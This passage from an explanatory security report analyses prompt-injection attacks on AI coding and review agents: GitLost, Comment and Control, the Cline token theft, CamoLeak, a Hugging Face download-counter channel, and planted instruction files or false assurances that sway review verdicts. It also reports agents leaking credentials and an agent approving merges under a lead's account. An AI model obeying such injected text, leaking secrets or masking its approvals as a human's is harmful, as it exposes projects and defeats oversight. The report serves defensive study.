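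An attacker can sometimes exploit a bot's permissions without stealing a credential. While monitoring public repositories, Microsoft found an issue on a copy of a large open-source documentation project, where an AI bot resolved issues by editing files and opening pull requests. The issue was disguised as a feature request and contained step-by-step instructions for adding a hidden script to a page. The bot followed them and opened a pull request. If someone had merged it and published the site, the script would have run in visitors' browsers and sent their login sessions to the attacker. Microsoft believes the person who filed the issue was using the copy to test attacks before disclosing or exploiting them. The attacker had no right to change the project, but the bot could propose changes, and a maintainer may check a proposal from the project's own bot less carefully.

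### GitLost and the other repositories

A job's GitHub token normally covers only one repository. Operators sometimes give the agent a second token that covers several, because a change in one repository can break code in another. Levi's *GitLost*, published by the security company Noma on 6 July 2026, describes what a stranger could do with such an agent.

The target was a workflow built with GitHub's Agentic Workflows. When someone assigned an issue, the workflow read the issue's title and text and posted a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Levi opened an issue in a public repository, written to look like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. Another automated job assigned the issue, which started the workflow. Its agent then fetched a README file from a private repository and posted the contents in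 a public comment.

The attacker needed a free account but no programming skill. GitHub had guardrails against such requests, and Levi tried several variations before a small change in wording got the model to comply. He doesn't report how many variations failed, so his demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works. His published evidence comes from repositories he controlled, and Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, found no confirmed case of the attack being used for real as of 7 September.

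Levi also writes that an attacker only had to find an organisation using this setup and wait. The setup matters because, according to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*, the agent's GitHub tools can by default read only the current repository and public ones, and an operator has to add a token before they can read other private repositories. This supports the title of Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), which attributes the leak to configuration.

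GitHub's defaults still contribute to the problem. Once the operator has added the token, a setting called allowed-repos controls which repositories the tools may open. If the operator leaves it out, the agent can open every repository the token covers, so someone who adds a broad token to compare two repositories exposes the others too.

Levi, quoted in *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, attributes the flaw to the agent's permissions and inputs coming from different places. The permissions covered the whole organisation, but the input came from a public page where anyone could write. No permission check failed, because the agent was allowed to read the private file and to comment on the issue.

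The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub had not answered questions from The Register, a technology news site, and had not added Noma's proposed warning to teams about sharing keys between repositories to its documentation. GitHub knew that Noma was going to publish. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* says that GitHub later updated its documentation, but it gives no details, and Kiteworks sells a competing approach to agent security.

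The product has since left its trial phase and is now open to every repository on github.com, according to Rojas's *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (2026), which dates the announcement to 28 October. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), the main protection is that the agent has read-only access by default, and separate jobs with their own permissions do the writing. InfoQ adds that this protection doesn't cover workflows in which the operator grants write access directly or adds custom jobs.

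Read-only access makes it harder for an attacker to change code. It would not have prevented GitLost, because the agent only had to read a private file and request that a comment be posted, and posting comments was its job.

GitLost resembles the 2025 attack on GitHub's connector for models, which Willison credits to Milanta and Beurer-Kellner in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. The agent in that attack had one user's access, while the GitLost agent had an organisation's access and ran unattended, so nobody was there to notice it opening the wrong repository.

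GitLost involved an agent that answers issues, but reviewers can have the same kind of access. GitHub's documentation includes a sample workflow that checks a pull request against two of the organisation's other repositories, one for shared libraries and one for configuration standards. It downloads both onto the runner before the agent starts. The allowed-repos setting limits what the agent can fetch through its GitHub tools, so it presumably doesn't stop the agent from reading files already on the disk. The sample uses pull_request, which keeps the extra token away from forks of a public project. An operator who switched to pull_request_target so that outsiders' changes got the same review would lose that protection.

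### Reading code and running it

All these attacks required a model to follow hostile instructions. If the review job runs the contributor's code, the attacker can skip that step, so the model's resistance to such instructions no longer matters.

Many reviewers run code in ways that people don't recognize as running code. A clear example is CodeRabbit, a commercial review service that combines language models with conventional tools that check code for known kinds of mistakes. One of these tools was RuboCop, which checks Ruby code. RuboCop reads its settings from a file in the repository, and those settings can make it load other Ruby code. In January 2025, researchers at Kudelski Security found that CodeRabbit ran RuboCop outside its sandbox. A pull request could therefore supply both the settings and the Ruby code, and CodeRabbit's server would run that code.

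That server held the company's own credentials in its environment variables, including the private key of the CodeRabbit app on GitHub. An attacker with that key could create tokens to read and write to the repositories where customers had installed the app. Kudelski put the number of repositories at about a million, some of them private. The researchers signed up as a customer and opened the pull request in their own repository, so they did not have to attack any of those projects.

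CodeRabbit disabled RuboCop within hours of the report, then replaced the exposed credentials and moved the tool into its sandbox. It said it had found no sign of misuse. Kudelski published the details in August 2025. A company that reviews its code with such a service could have properly secured its own runners and still been exposed, because the failure was on a machine that many customers shared.

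RuboCop's settings file is easy to misjudge because it looks like data. So are the settings that Gemini CLI loaded from its working folder until April 2026. Such settings can name programs for the agent to start, so a file that a stranger had added could take effect before the model read any of the change.

A reviewer that runs a project's tests to check whether a change works also runs any code the contributor put in those tests. Installing a package can run code too, because many package systems let the author add a step that runs during installation.

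The hostile code doesn't have to be in the repository. In 2026, 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI systems, demonstrated an attack that used a clean repository. The hostile code arrived only when an agent followed the set-up instructions, so a scan of the files couldn't find it. A reviewer that only reads such a repository might misjudge its quality, but one that tries to build it may run code that nobody has reviewed.

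Isbarov and colleagues ran five harmless review tasks to see how different protections would affect them, and removing the agent's shell access broke one. Without a shell, a reviewer can still guess whether a test would pass, but it can't run the test to check.

### The Cline release

On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line agent from Cline's account on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. According to Cline's post-mortem, the release, version 2.3.0, matched the previous version except for an added installation step that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source agent, on the user's machine. Cline released a corrected version about eight hours later and revoked the token.

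How the token was stolen is less clear. Eight days before the release, the security researcher Adnan Khan had described a way to reach Cline's publishing credentials, starting from a GitHub issue. Cline used Claude to sort new issues in a workflow that anyone could trigger and that pasted the issue's title into the prompt. Khan showed that a malicious title could make Claude run an attacker's code on the workflow's runner.

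The issue-sorting job had no publishing token to steal, but it shared a build cache with the job that published Cline's nightly releases. A build cache stores downloaded files so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again. An attacker who got onto the issue-sorting job's runner could replace files in the cache, and the release job would later load and run the altered files with the publishing credentials in its environment.

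Cline removed the vulnerable workflow after Khan's article appeared, but at least one publishing token must have remained valid, because the attacker used it on 17 February. Isbarov and colleagues cite the post-mortem as a case in which prompt injection led to cache poisoning and credential theft. That is the most likely explanation, because the timing fits and the method was public. The release alone proves that someone had the token, but not how they got it.

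The attacker used the access for something fairly mild, installing OpenClaw. It is a legitimate program, though most people wouldn't want an agent with broad access to their computer installed without warning. The same installation step could have delivered malware to every developer who updated that morning.

The valuable credentials in this case were in a later job, which trusted files that the issue-sorting job could change. An operator who checked the issue-sorting job for them would have found little and might have called it safe. A full list of what a reviewer can reach therefore has to include everything it can write to that another job will later read, such as caches, stored build results and branches.

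### Why simulated tests miss these attacks

Testing an agent on real infrastructure is slow, so researchers usually simulate it. The test program gives the model a fake shell or mailbox, intercepts each command and returns a prepared answer. AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu are well-known examples. Isbarov and colleagues recreated a set of attacks on review jobs in all three systems and compared the predicted results with what happened on GitHub.

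The comparison covered 69 combinations of attack, model and task. On real runners, 14 succeeded and 55 failed.

| Simulator | Real attacks predicted (of 14) | Real attacks missed | False alarms (of 55) | Agreement with live runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 71.4% | 8 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 100% | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 100% | 0 | 79.7% |

The agreement rates in the last column are misleading on their own. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted that every attack would fail, so they were right about the 55 of 69 that did (79.7%) but missed all 14 that succeeded. AgentDojo has the lowest agreement rate, but it is the only one of the three that correctly predicted any successful attack.

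Simulated tests miss some attacks because the simulated runner is empty. A model may obey a hostile instruction and look for the GitHub token in the repository's configuration, but the checkout component that would have put it there hasn't run. The simulated shell returns an empty result, and the test records a failed attack. On a real runner, the same behaviour would have returned a live credential.

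The simulator can also overstate what an attack achieves, because it lacks some of the real runners' protections. In AgentDojo, instructions to print the GitHub token from an environment variable or to send data to an outside server could appear to succeed. On the real runners, the sandbox had removed the variable from the shell's environment, and network rules blocked the connection.

The exact percentages should be treated with some caution. Isbarov and colleagues started from ten attack tasks, six of which depended on things that exist only on a live runner, such as a saved token or a loaded instruction file. A simulator without those things was bound to miss these attacks, so different tasks would have produced a different miss rate. The 69 combinations also reuse the same few attacks across five models. The researchers give a 95% interval of 45.4% to 88.3% for AgentDojo's miss rate,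 but this interval treats the 14 successful combinations as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

They also acknowledge that these simulators were not designed to imitate a GitHub runner, and that one which included the runner's files and credentials would do better. Building one would require knowing in advance where every credential ends up, and Anthropic, Google and CodeRabbit each got that wrong about their own products. A good AgentDojo score may still be useful evidence about how likely a model is to follow hostile text, but it gives an operator little reason to believe that the credentials on a particular runner are safe.

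## How stolen data leaves

After an agent reads a credential on a runner, the credential still has to leave through an exit channel, because the attacker usually can't see the runner. Who can observe that channel depends partly on whether the repository is public.

| Exit channel | Who can observe it: public repository | Who can observe it: private repository |
|---|---|---|
| Review comment or reply to an issue | Anyone | People with access to the repository |
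| Job summary or log | Anyone with a GitHub account | People with access to the repository |
| Commit or new pull request | Anyone | People with access to the repository |
| Web request to an outside server | The server's owner | The server's owner |
| Image or link in an answer | The owner of the site it points to, once a reader's browser loads it | The same |
| Request to a domain on an approved list | Anyone who can see traces of the request there, such as a download count | The same |

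Making a repository private hides its comments, logs and commits from outsiders, but data can still leave through other channels that the repository's access rules don't control.

### When the review comment is public

A common precaution is a firewall that blocks the runner from contacting any server not on an approved list, so the agent can't send a key straight to the attacker's machine. But the agent can still put the key in a review comment. GitHub has to be on the approved list for the agent to do its job, and the firewall checks only the destination, so it treats a comment containing a stolen key the same as one about a spelling mistake. GitHub then shows the comment to everyone.

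The security engineer Aonan Guan built a family of attacks on this weakness with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes how the attacks worked against products from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The name "Comment and Control" plays on "command and control", the server from which an attacker normally directs hijacked machines. These attacks need no such server, because the attacker writes the instructions on GitHub and collects the results there. The attacks were research demonstrations, and OffSeq's April 2026 threat record, *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, lists no known use by real attackers.

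The first target was Claude Code Security Review, a component from Anthropic that checks pull requests for security holes. It put the pull request's title into the prompt unfiltered, set no limits on Claude's tools, and passed all its environment variables to the programs Claude ran. A hostile title made Claude collect the operator's Anthropic key and the job's GitHub token and report them as a security finding, which the component posted as a comment. The same text appeared in the job's log, which maintainers rarely read.

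According to Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, the attacker could afterwards change the pull request's title back to something ordinary, close the request and delete the bot's comment to remove traces of the attack. As Guan acknowledges, the attack works only if a project has chosen to give secrets to jobs that process outsiders' pull requests.

The researchers attacked Google's component for Gemini CLI through an issue. The component put the issue's title, text and comments into the prompt. A hostile title and a series of comments, including one disguised as trusted material, overrode Google's safety instructions. Gemini then publicly posted the operator's Gemini key.

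GitHub's Copilot agent, which writes code for issues assigned to it, was harder to attack because GitHub removed secrets from the shell's environment, scanned commits for credentials before uploading them, and ran the agent behind a firewall. The attack also needed a victim to assign the issue to Copilot. The researchers hid their instructions in an HTML comment, so the victim saw only a harmless request.

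All three protections failed:

- The environment filter covered the shell but not the programs running alongside it, which still held the secrets. Claude Code and Gemini CLI had similar gaps.
- The scanner looked for text in the usual format of a GitHub token, and the agent had saved its findings in an encoded form.
- The firewall allowed traffic to github.com, so the agent could upload the encoded file as a commit in a new pull request.

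The 158 KB file contained four credentials, including the job's GitHub token, a personal access token and a token for Copilot's service. The attacker only had to download the file from the pull request and decode it.

### What the vendors changed, and what they did not announce

All three companies accepted the reports and paid for them. Anthropic paid $100 and rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity. It blocked the one system command that the demonstration had used to list credentials. Guan objects that other commands reveal the same information, and says the operator should allow only the tools a review needs. He told SecurityWeek that he had not attempted a full bypass of the repaired version (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*).

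Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to Gemini's system prompt, but did not change the agent's tools. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan then submitted Copilot's filtering code, which showed that GitHub had meant to prevent this exposure. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. It called the exposure an architectural limitation and said it was exploring ways to restrict it further.

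None of the three companies published a security advisory or obtained a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue that security teams use to track flaws. Lyons reports Guan's complaint that some users had pinned their set-up to a vulnerable version. Pinning stops updates from changing a component's behaviour without warning, but it also stops fixes from arriving automatically, so without an advisory these users might never learn that they needed to update. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* made the same criticism. The companies did not answer Lyons's questions.

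One argument for the vendors is that an advisory usually lists the version that fixes the problem, and no version fixes prompt injection. Anthropic also said that its component "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". In its documentation, it tells operators to use the component only on trusted pull requests and recommends requiring a maintainer's approval before the job runs for any outside contributor.

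That case is fairly weak. Anthropic updated this part of the documentation after Guan's report, and operators who had already installed the component had little reason to reread it. Anthropic had also changed the code, so there was a safer version to recommend. And in June 2026, a flaw in Claude Code that also depended on prompt injection did get a CVE, with a much lower severity score. Because the vendors had written no advisories, OffSeq could not confirm in its record whether patches existed, and it sent readers to vendor advisories that did not exist.

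### Private code in the address of an image

Private source code is much longer than a credential and, unlike a credential, can't be revoked once someone has copied it. In 2025, two demonstrations by Omer Mayraz of Legit Security showed that source code could leak too, through the browser of a developer who was allowed to read it.

Chat assistants usually format their answers in Markdown, a simple notation that can include an image by giving its web address. The reader's browser fetches the image automatically, and whoever runs the image's server can see the address it requested, including any extra text added to it. If a hidden instruction makes the assistant write private data into the address, the browser sends that data to the attacker's server when it displays the answer, so the attacker doesn't need to see the conversation. A firewall on the runner can't block the request, which comes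 from the reader's own computer.

Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* describes an earlier leak of this kind from the assistant in the VS Code editor. GitHub fixed the leak by blocking images from untrusted domains. Willison lists ChatGPT, Google Bard and Amazon Q among the products that had already had the same problem.

Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* reports that in 2025 a single hidden comment could make Duo leak private source code and insert untrusted HTML, the language of web pages, into its answers. Willison, in a piece with the same title, discusses an example that directed Duo to open a second merge request (GitLab's term for a pull request) in an internal project. The code at risk therefore extended beyond the page the developer was viewing.

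Cyber Security News' *GitLab Duo Vulnerability* dates the disclosure to February 2025, and GitLab has since repaired the way Duo displays HTML. Displaying untrusted HTML is an old web mistake with a conventional repair, so Techzine's *Vulnerability in GitLab assistant enabled code theft* is half right to argue that the flaw had little to do with AI because Duo failed to check its input. But the hidden instruction was ordinary English, which no input check can reliably separate from a harmless remark, and Techzine adds that the risk remains after the repair.

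Mayraz's second demonstration, CamoLeak, targeted Copilot Chat on GitHub's website. GitHub already restricted the servers from which its pages could load images, but it allowed pictures from elsewhere if they were fetched through its own relay, Camo. Nudge Security's *CamoLeak* (2025) explains that the attack supplied image addresses that went through Camo. These addresses satisfied GitHub's policy because Camo was a trusted domain, but requests for them still carried encoded data out of the victim's browser.

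The attacker hid the instructions in a pull request's description, inside a comment that GitHub doesn't display. Underhill (2025) points out in *CamoLeak* that when a developer asked Copilot Chat a question, it worked with that developer's permissions, so it could open private repositories that the attacker could not. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* reports that Mayraz extracted keys for Amazon's cloud service and details of undisclosed security bugs. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* adds that he could also control Copilot's answers, for instance to make it recommend malicious code, and rates the flaw's severity 9.6 out of 10.

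Mayraz reported CamoLeak in June 2025. According to MintMCP, GitHub disabled images in Copilot Chat on 14 August, almost two months before the public disclosure on 8 October. The fix removed a feature for users, but it works however the attacker encodes the data. If GitHub had tried to detect suspicious addresses instead, it would have had to guess each new encoding.

Gülen (2025) describes the method that Mayraz discovered, but the news article's headline, *Attackers used AI prompts to silently exfiltrate code from GitHub repositories*, makes it sound as if attackers had stolen code.

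### A download counter on an approved site

Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages normally needs permission to visit a new site, but Anthropic had approved some sites in advance, including Hugging Face. The approval covered every page on Hugging Face, where anyone can open an account and publish files.

*CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the advisory's entry in GitLab's database, explains how this could let data out. Hugging Face counts certain file requests as downloads. An attacker could publish files there, use prompt injection to make Claude Code request them in a pattern that encoded the stolen data, and recover the data from the download counts. Claude Code would never contact the attacker's server. The operator's list of permitted tools did not stop these requests, because the built-in approval bypassed it.

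The data at risk included files, environment variables and command output. The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 until it was fixed in 2.1.163, and the advisory rates its severity as medium, at 6.5 out of 10. The attacker still had to get the model to read hostile text, and could not use the channel to change anything.

The security company Novee reported the flaw and presented it at the Black Hat conference in August 2026, together with attacks on Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. Underhill (2026) says in *Black Hat 2026* that Novee found the weaknesses in the vendors' own repositories, running their default settings. The attacks were demonstrations, but they are stronger evidence than tests on a setup the researchers had weakened themselves. SC Media describes the Hugging Face channel as a later discovery, made after an attack in which instructions hidden in an issue let Novee run code on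 the runner. Anthropic issued several patches during the process.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* and a record by the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE (2026) both list the affected versions, so a company could learn about the problem from the CVE without following Anthropic's announcements. Guan had wanted the same for his own findings.

Two earlier flaws in Claude Code also came from approved lists. In August 2025, OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025) recorded that the list of commands Claude Code could run without asking was so broad that an attacker could use it to read a file and send the contents over the network. In February 2026, OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026) recorded a faulty check on trusted web addresses, which let requests go automatically to domains an attacker controlled.

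Anthropic could correct both by tightening the check. The Hugging Face case is harder to fix because the check worked as written and the domain was genuine. Approving a domain means trusting everyone who can publish there or see what visitors do. On Hugging Face or GitHub, that includes any stranger with an account.

### What a secret scanner can recognise

Many credentials have a recognisable format. GitHub's tokens, for example, begin with a few fixed letters, so a scanner can search outgoing text for those letters followed by characters of the right kind. This catches the common accidents in which a program prints a key into a log or someone commits one.

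Pattern scanning works badly against deliberate theft. A reversible change to the text can remove the pattern and still let the attacker restore the original. The encoded file passed the scan this way in the Copilot demonstration, and Microsoft had Claude alter an Anthropic key to remove its pattern. The operator can configure the scanner to recognize some common encodings, but a language model can apply a rule that the attacker has just made up. A scanner that checks for the actual secret values instead of their formats has the same weakness. It can find an exact copy of a password that has no standard format, but not a transformed copy.

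Proprietary code has no distinctive pattern that a filter could find and remove. A function from a private repository looks like one from a public repository, and it is secret because of who owns it, which the text doesn't show. Comparing everything the reviewer sends out with the company's own code would cause constant false alarms during internal reviews, because a reviewer has good reasons to quote the code it is discussing. The comparison would also miss a plain-English description of how a secret algorithm works, which may be enough for a competitor.

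In CamoLeak, a scanner that looks for known secret formats might have caught the cloud keys if they had been sent unaltered, but it could not have recognised a description of an undisclosed bug.

### Which thefts are confirmed

The unauthorised Cline release in February 2026 involved a real theft rather than a demonstration. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the stolen token still worked eight days after Cline began replacing its credentials because staff had deleted the wrong token and the npm page they used to check their work showed no active tokens.

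Cline had also received a warning. Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) recounts that on 10 February, the day after he published the flaw, an anonymous sender emailed him claiming to hold working Cline credentials. He told Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked all its credentials. The unauthorised release came six days after that reply.

Public records also strengthen the case that the theft began with prompt injection. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, searched GH Archive, an independent record of public GitHub activity, and recovered a deleted issue from 28 January. Its title contained an injected instruction modelled on one from Khan's test repository, which had been public while Khan was still trying to reach Cline. The account that opened the issue closed it about five minutes later and renamed it "user error". Khan separately noticed strange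 failures in Cline's nightly release jobs between 31 January and 3 February, which showed signs of a cache-poisoning tool he had written.

How the token left is less certain. Bargury concludes that the attack sent Cline's secrets to an outside server. But the attacker had deleted the scripts that would prove it, and the server address Bargury found came from the same account's activity two days before the attack on Cline. If he is right, the thief used an ordinary web request, the only channel in the table that blocking unknown servers is designed to close.

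Bargury thinks the thief was probably a bug hunter, though Cline had not agreed to a test. The same account had been probing a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for security testers, and the altered release installed a legitimate program.

Data can also be exposed without evidence of theft. According to The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (September 2026), researchers at Glow found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations in public repositories, where they had ended up during AI-assisted code reviews. Anyone could have copied the images, but their presence in public repositories doesn't establish that a thief took them or that a hostile instruction put them there.

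The Cline thief stole only credentials, and since Cline is open source, its main repository held no private code to steal. The short list of confirmed cases is weak evidence that such thefts are rare, because copying a key from a public comment leaves no mark on the comment, and an attacker can edit or delete much of the other evidence. Cline learned that its token was still active because the thief used it to publish something.

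## How the code's author can sway the verdict

An author who wants flawed code accepted only needs the reviewer to miss the flaw or call it harmless. This takes no credential, shell command or network connection. The attack is hard to notice because a review that misses a planted flaw looks like a review of sound code. Someone who can read the code may still catch the flaw, but a client who isn't allowed to see the code must rely on the verdict.

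Taking privileges away from the reviewer doesn't stop the attack. Isbarov and colleagues tested several protections against nine attacks delivered through pull requests, four of which targeted the verdict. All four still worked when the checkout component no longer saved the GitHub token, when the researchers restricted the agent's tools, and when the agent could only give advice. The last restriction stopped the agent from merging code on its own, but its reviews still missed the flaw.

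### The same flaw, with and without a planted file

In GitInject's approval scenario, a pull request adds a module that protects a website against forged requests by checking a secret token. Secure code compares the token it receives with the correct one in a way whose timing doesn't reveal where they differ. According to a comment in the module, it does this, but the code uses an ordinary comparison, which can stop at the first character that differs. An attacker who times many attempts may therefore be able to work out the token piece by piece.

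Claude reported the unsafe comparison when the pull request contained no instruction file. The researchers then added a CLAUDE.md that placed such comparisons outside the scope of the review. With that file present, Claude wrote that the module handled them appropriately, and it reported only problems unrelated to security. This was worse than not mentioning the comparison, because the review assured the maintainers that the flawed line was fine.

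The comparison matters because a reviewer can miss a subtle flaw even without an attack. Isbarov and colleagues describe only one run without the file, but Claude probably didn't catch the flaw by luck, since it also caught it in every GitHub run where the hostile text was in the description.

### Describing the code as safe

An author can also sway a review with a false statement, such as a claim that the code is secure. This isn't strictly a prompt injection, because it contains no instruction, so a model that refuses all untrusted instructions may still be swayed by it.

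*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the description of a file affects a model's judgement. It used 497 files from open-source projects, of which 247 had a known vulnerability and 250 were versions in which the developers had fixed one. Six models judged every file five times, each time with a different description in the prompt. One description was neutral, two suggested or asserted that the file had a flaw, and two suggested or asserted that it had none.

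The table compares the neutral description with the firm assertion that the file was free of a particular type of flaw.

| Model | Vulnerable files flagged: neutral | Vulnerable files flagged: "no flaw" | Patched files passed: neutral | Patched files passed: "no flaw" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 98.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 31.6% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 4.8% | 50.8% |
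| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 7.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 4.3% | 45.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 12.0% | 28.8% |

GPT-4o mini almost stopped flagging files. Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 6.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. After a mere suggestion that the code was safe, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 each lost less than two points, but Claude 3.5 Haiku lost 53.8.

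The high detection rates under the neutral description are misleading. Opus 4.5 passed only 12.0% of the patched files, so it flagged nearly everything. A program that flagged every file without reading it would score 100% on the vulnerable ones. However, the researchers checked a sample of the alerts on patched files and found that 57.5% of Opus 4.5's pointed to real bugs unrelated to the one the developers had fixed. The average for all six models was 25%.

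The researchers also checked whether the models had flagged the vulnerable files for the right reason. Under the neutral description, 54.0% of Opus 4.5's alerts and 42.4% of Sonnet 4.5's identified the known vulnerability. With a false assurance that the code had no flaw, those shares rose to 61.5% and 58.5%. Multiplying these shares by the detection rates shows that Opus 4.5 found about 52% of the known vulnerabilities with the neutral description and 55% with the false assurance, while Sonnet 4.5 found 41% and 44%.

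The false assurance made these two models raise fewer alerts, but they seem to have found about as many of the known vulnerabilities as before. The fall in Sonnet 4.5's detection rate therefore overstates the harm. The same is not true of GPT-4o mini, which correctly identified only 8 of the 247 vulnerabilities after the assurance.

### From a biased prompt to a real pull request

In those tests, the researchers put the false assurance in their own prompt, where an outside author normally couldn't put it. So Alexopoulos and colleagues also wrote pull requests that put 33 known vulnerabilities back into copies of 20 open-source projects. Claude Code reviewed 17 of them, using the projects' own review instructions, and CodeRabbit reviewed the other 16.

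When the description only named the changed files, Claude Code rejected 16 of the 17 code changes it reviewed, and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16. The researchers traced CodeRabbit's three misses to a bug in its software. Stock claims, such as saying that an expert had written the code, did not reliably help the attacker and sometimes made the reviewer more likely to flag the code.

However, attackers who could practice on a copy of the reviewer got 32 of the 33 vulnerable changes approved. In one case, Claude Code gave a security score of 10 out of 10 to a change that let users bypass access controls. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a reviewer's explanations can also help an attacker get vulnerable code approved.

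### Withholding the author's description

If the author's words mislead the reviewer, the operator can keep them out of the review. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested this on the 32 approved changes. Withholding the pull request's description restored detection in 16 of them. Also withholding the commit message and code comments restored it in 12 of the other 16. The reviewer had already approved the last four with the neutral description, so withholding the author's words worked in every case where the wording had changed the verdict.

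Withholding only the description worked much better for Claude Code, which then caught 12 of its 17 changes, than for CodeRabbit, which caught 4 of 15. CodeRabbit seems to have relied more on the commit messages and comments, so an operator who removes only the description might gain very little.

Withholding the description also has a drawback, because the reviewer can't check whether the code does what its author promised. Claude Code caught some of the stock claims by noticing that a change described as a security improvement actually removed a protection. An operator could instead run two reviews, one that looks for vulnerabilities in the code alone and another that compares the code with the description. The researchers did not test this arrangement, and it would not help against a planted instruction file, which the harness loads separately.

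Alexopoulos and colleagues suggest that, as an immediate measure, projects could stop running AI security reviews on pull requests from untrusted contributors, because the reviews may create false confidence. That seems too strong for a project where a person also reviews the code. The AI reviewer can still find honest mistakes, and a vulnerability it reports is worth checking, whoever wrote the change. But the maintainers shouldn't treat a clean review of a stranger's code as evidence that the code is safe.

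### Malware that addresses AI scanners

Some malware authors have already tried to trick AI tools into clearing their code. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malicious program uploaded anonymously in early June 2025 to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. The program contained text meant to make an AI model report that it had found no malware. Check Point tested the text on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and it didn't work on either. The program looked unfinished, and the researchers could only guess why its author had included the text.

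Koi Security, which sells tools for vetting software packages, found a similar attempt in an npm package disguised as an extension for ESLint, a popular tool that checks JavaScript code. The package contained a sentence assuring AI tools that the code was legitimate, but installing the package sent the machine's environment variables to the attacker. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it had 18,988 downloads and was still available that December, nearly two years after its upload.

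Koi doesn't know whether the sentence fooled any tool, and the downloads don't show that it did. A public scanning project had identified one version of the package as malicious in February 2024, but the package survived because the vulnerability databases didn't flag later versions and npm didn't remove any of them. Koi's scanner, which looks for attempts to manipulate AI tools, caught the package because of the sentence.

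AI reviewers can also be good at spotting malicious changes. Datadog, a maker of system-monitoring software, uses a language model to check every pull request in its own repositories. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* reports that Datadog's tool detected every malicious commit in a collection of known npm attacks, with a false positive rate of 0.03%. On a test set of hundreds of pull requests, the average of its success rates on malicious and harmless changes was above 93.5%, so it caught at least 87% of the malicious ones even if it made no mistakes on the harmless ones.

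These are a vendor's results for its own product. Datadog's security testers tried to fool the tool with prompt injections, but Lamb and colleagues don't say how often this worked. Code that sends passwords to a stranger's server is also easier to recognise as malicious than GitInject's unsafe comparison, which could pass for an honest mistake.

### When an AI approval counts toward merging

A false approval does more damage when it replaces a person's. Since 1 September 2026, Copilot's approval can do so if an administrator allows it. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that administrators can limit these approvals to certain file paths, so a project could allow them for documentation but not for code that handles passwords. New commits cancel the approval, which stops an author from getting a harmless version approved and then adding something else.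 These limits reduce what Copilot can wrongly approve, but they don't make it harder for an author to mislead Copilot.

Anthropic released a similar feature, now in public beta, in November 2026 as part of Claude Ship, a set of reviewing agents. In *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, Smith (2026) describes Claude Ship as an attempt to relieve overloaded human reviewers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, a policy file sets how many people must approve changes to each part of a repository and where Claude may approve them. If GitHub requires one approval, Claude can give it.

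Anthropic warns operators about several ways that a change could merge without human review. For example, if the policy requires no human reviewers, a bot's pull request can merge without a person looking at it. A rule that lets Claude approve changes doesn't itself start a code review, so Claude can approve an unreviewed change. In that case, the attacker wouldn't need to sway a verdict. However, Anthropic reads the policy from the default branch, so a pull request can't loosen the rules for its own approval.

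An AI approval can count even where nobody has turned on such a feature. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarises a paper by Adam Manji, technical lead at the financial technology startup Bashi AI. Of 263 merges that needed a second person's approval, 71 relied only on an approval that a coding agent had submitted through Manji's account. GitHub recorded these approvals as Manji's own, and he had no record of which ones he had decided himself.

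The case shows that a rule requiring human approval can fail without anyone noticing, though it involved no attack and one startup can't show how common the practice is. According to Pipeline Mag, GitHub prevents its own Copilot agent from approving changes this way, but it doesn't stop other companies' agents that use a person's login. If an attacker misled one of those agents into approving a change, the project's history would show that a person had approved it.

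## How well models resist injected instructions

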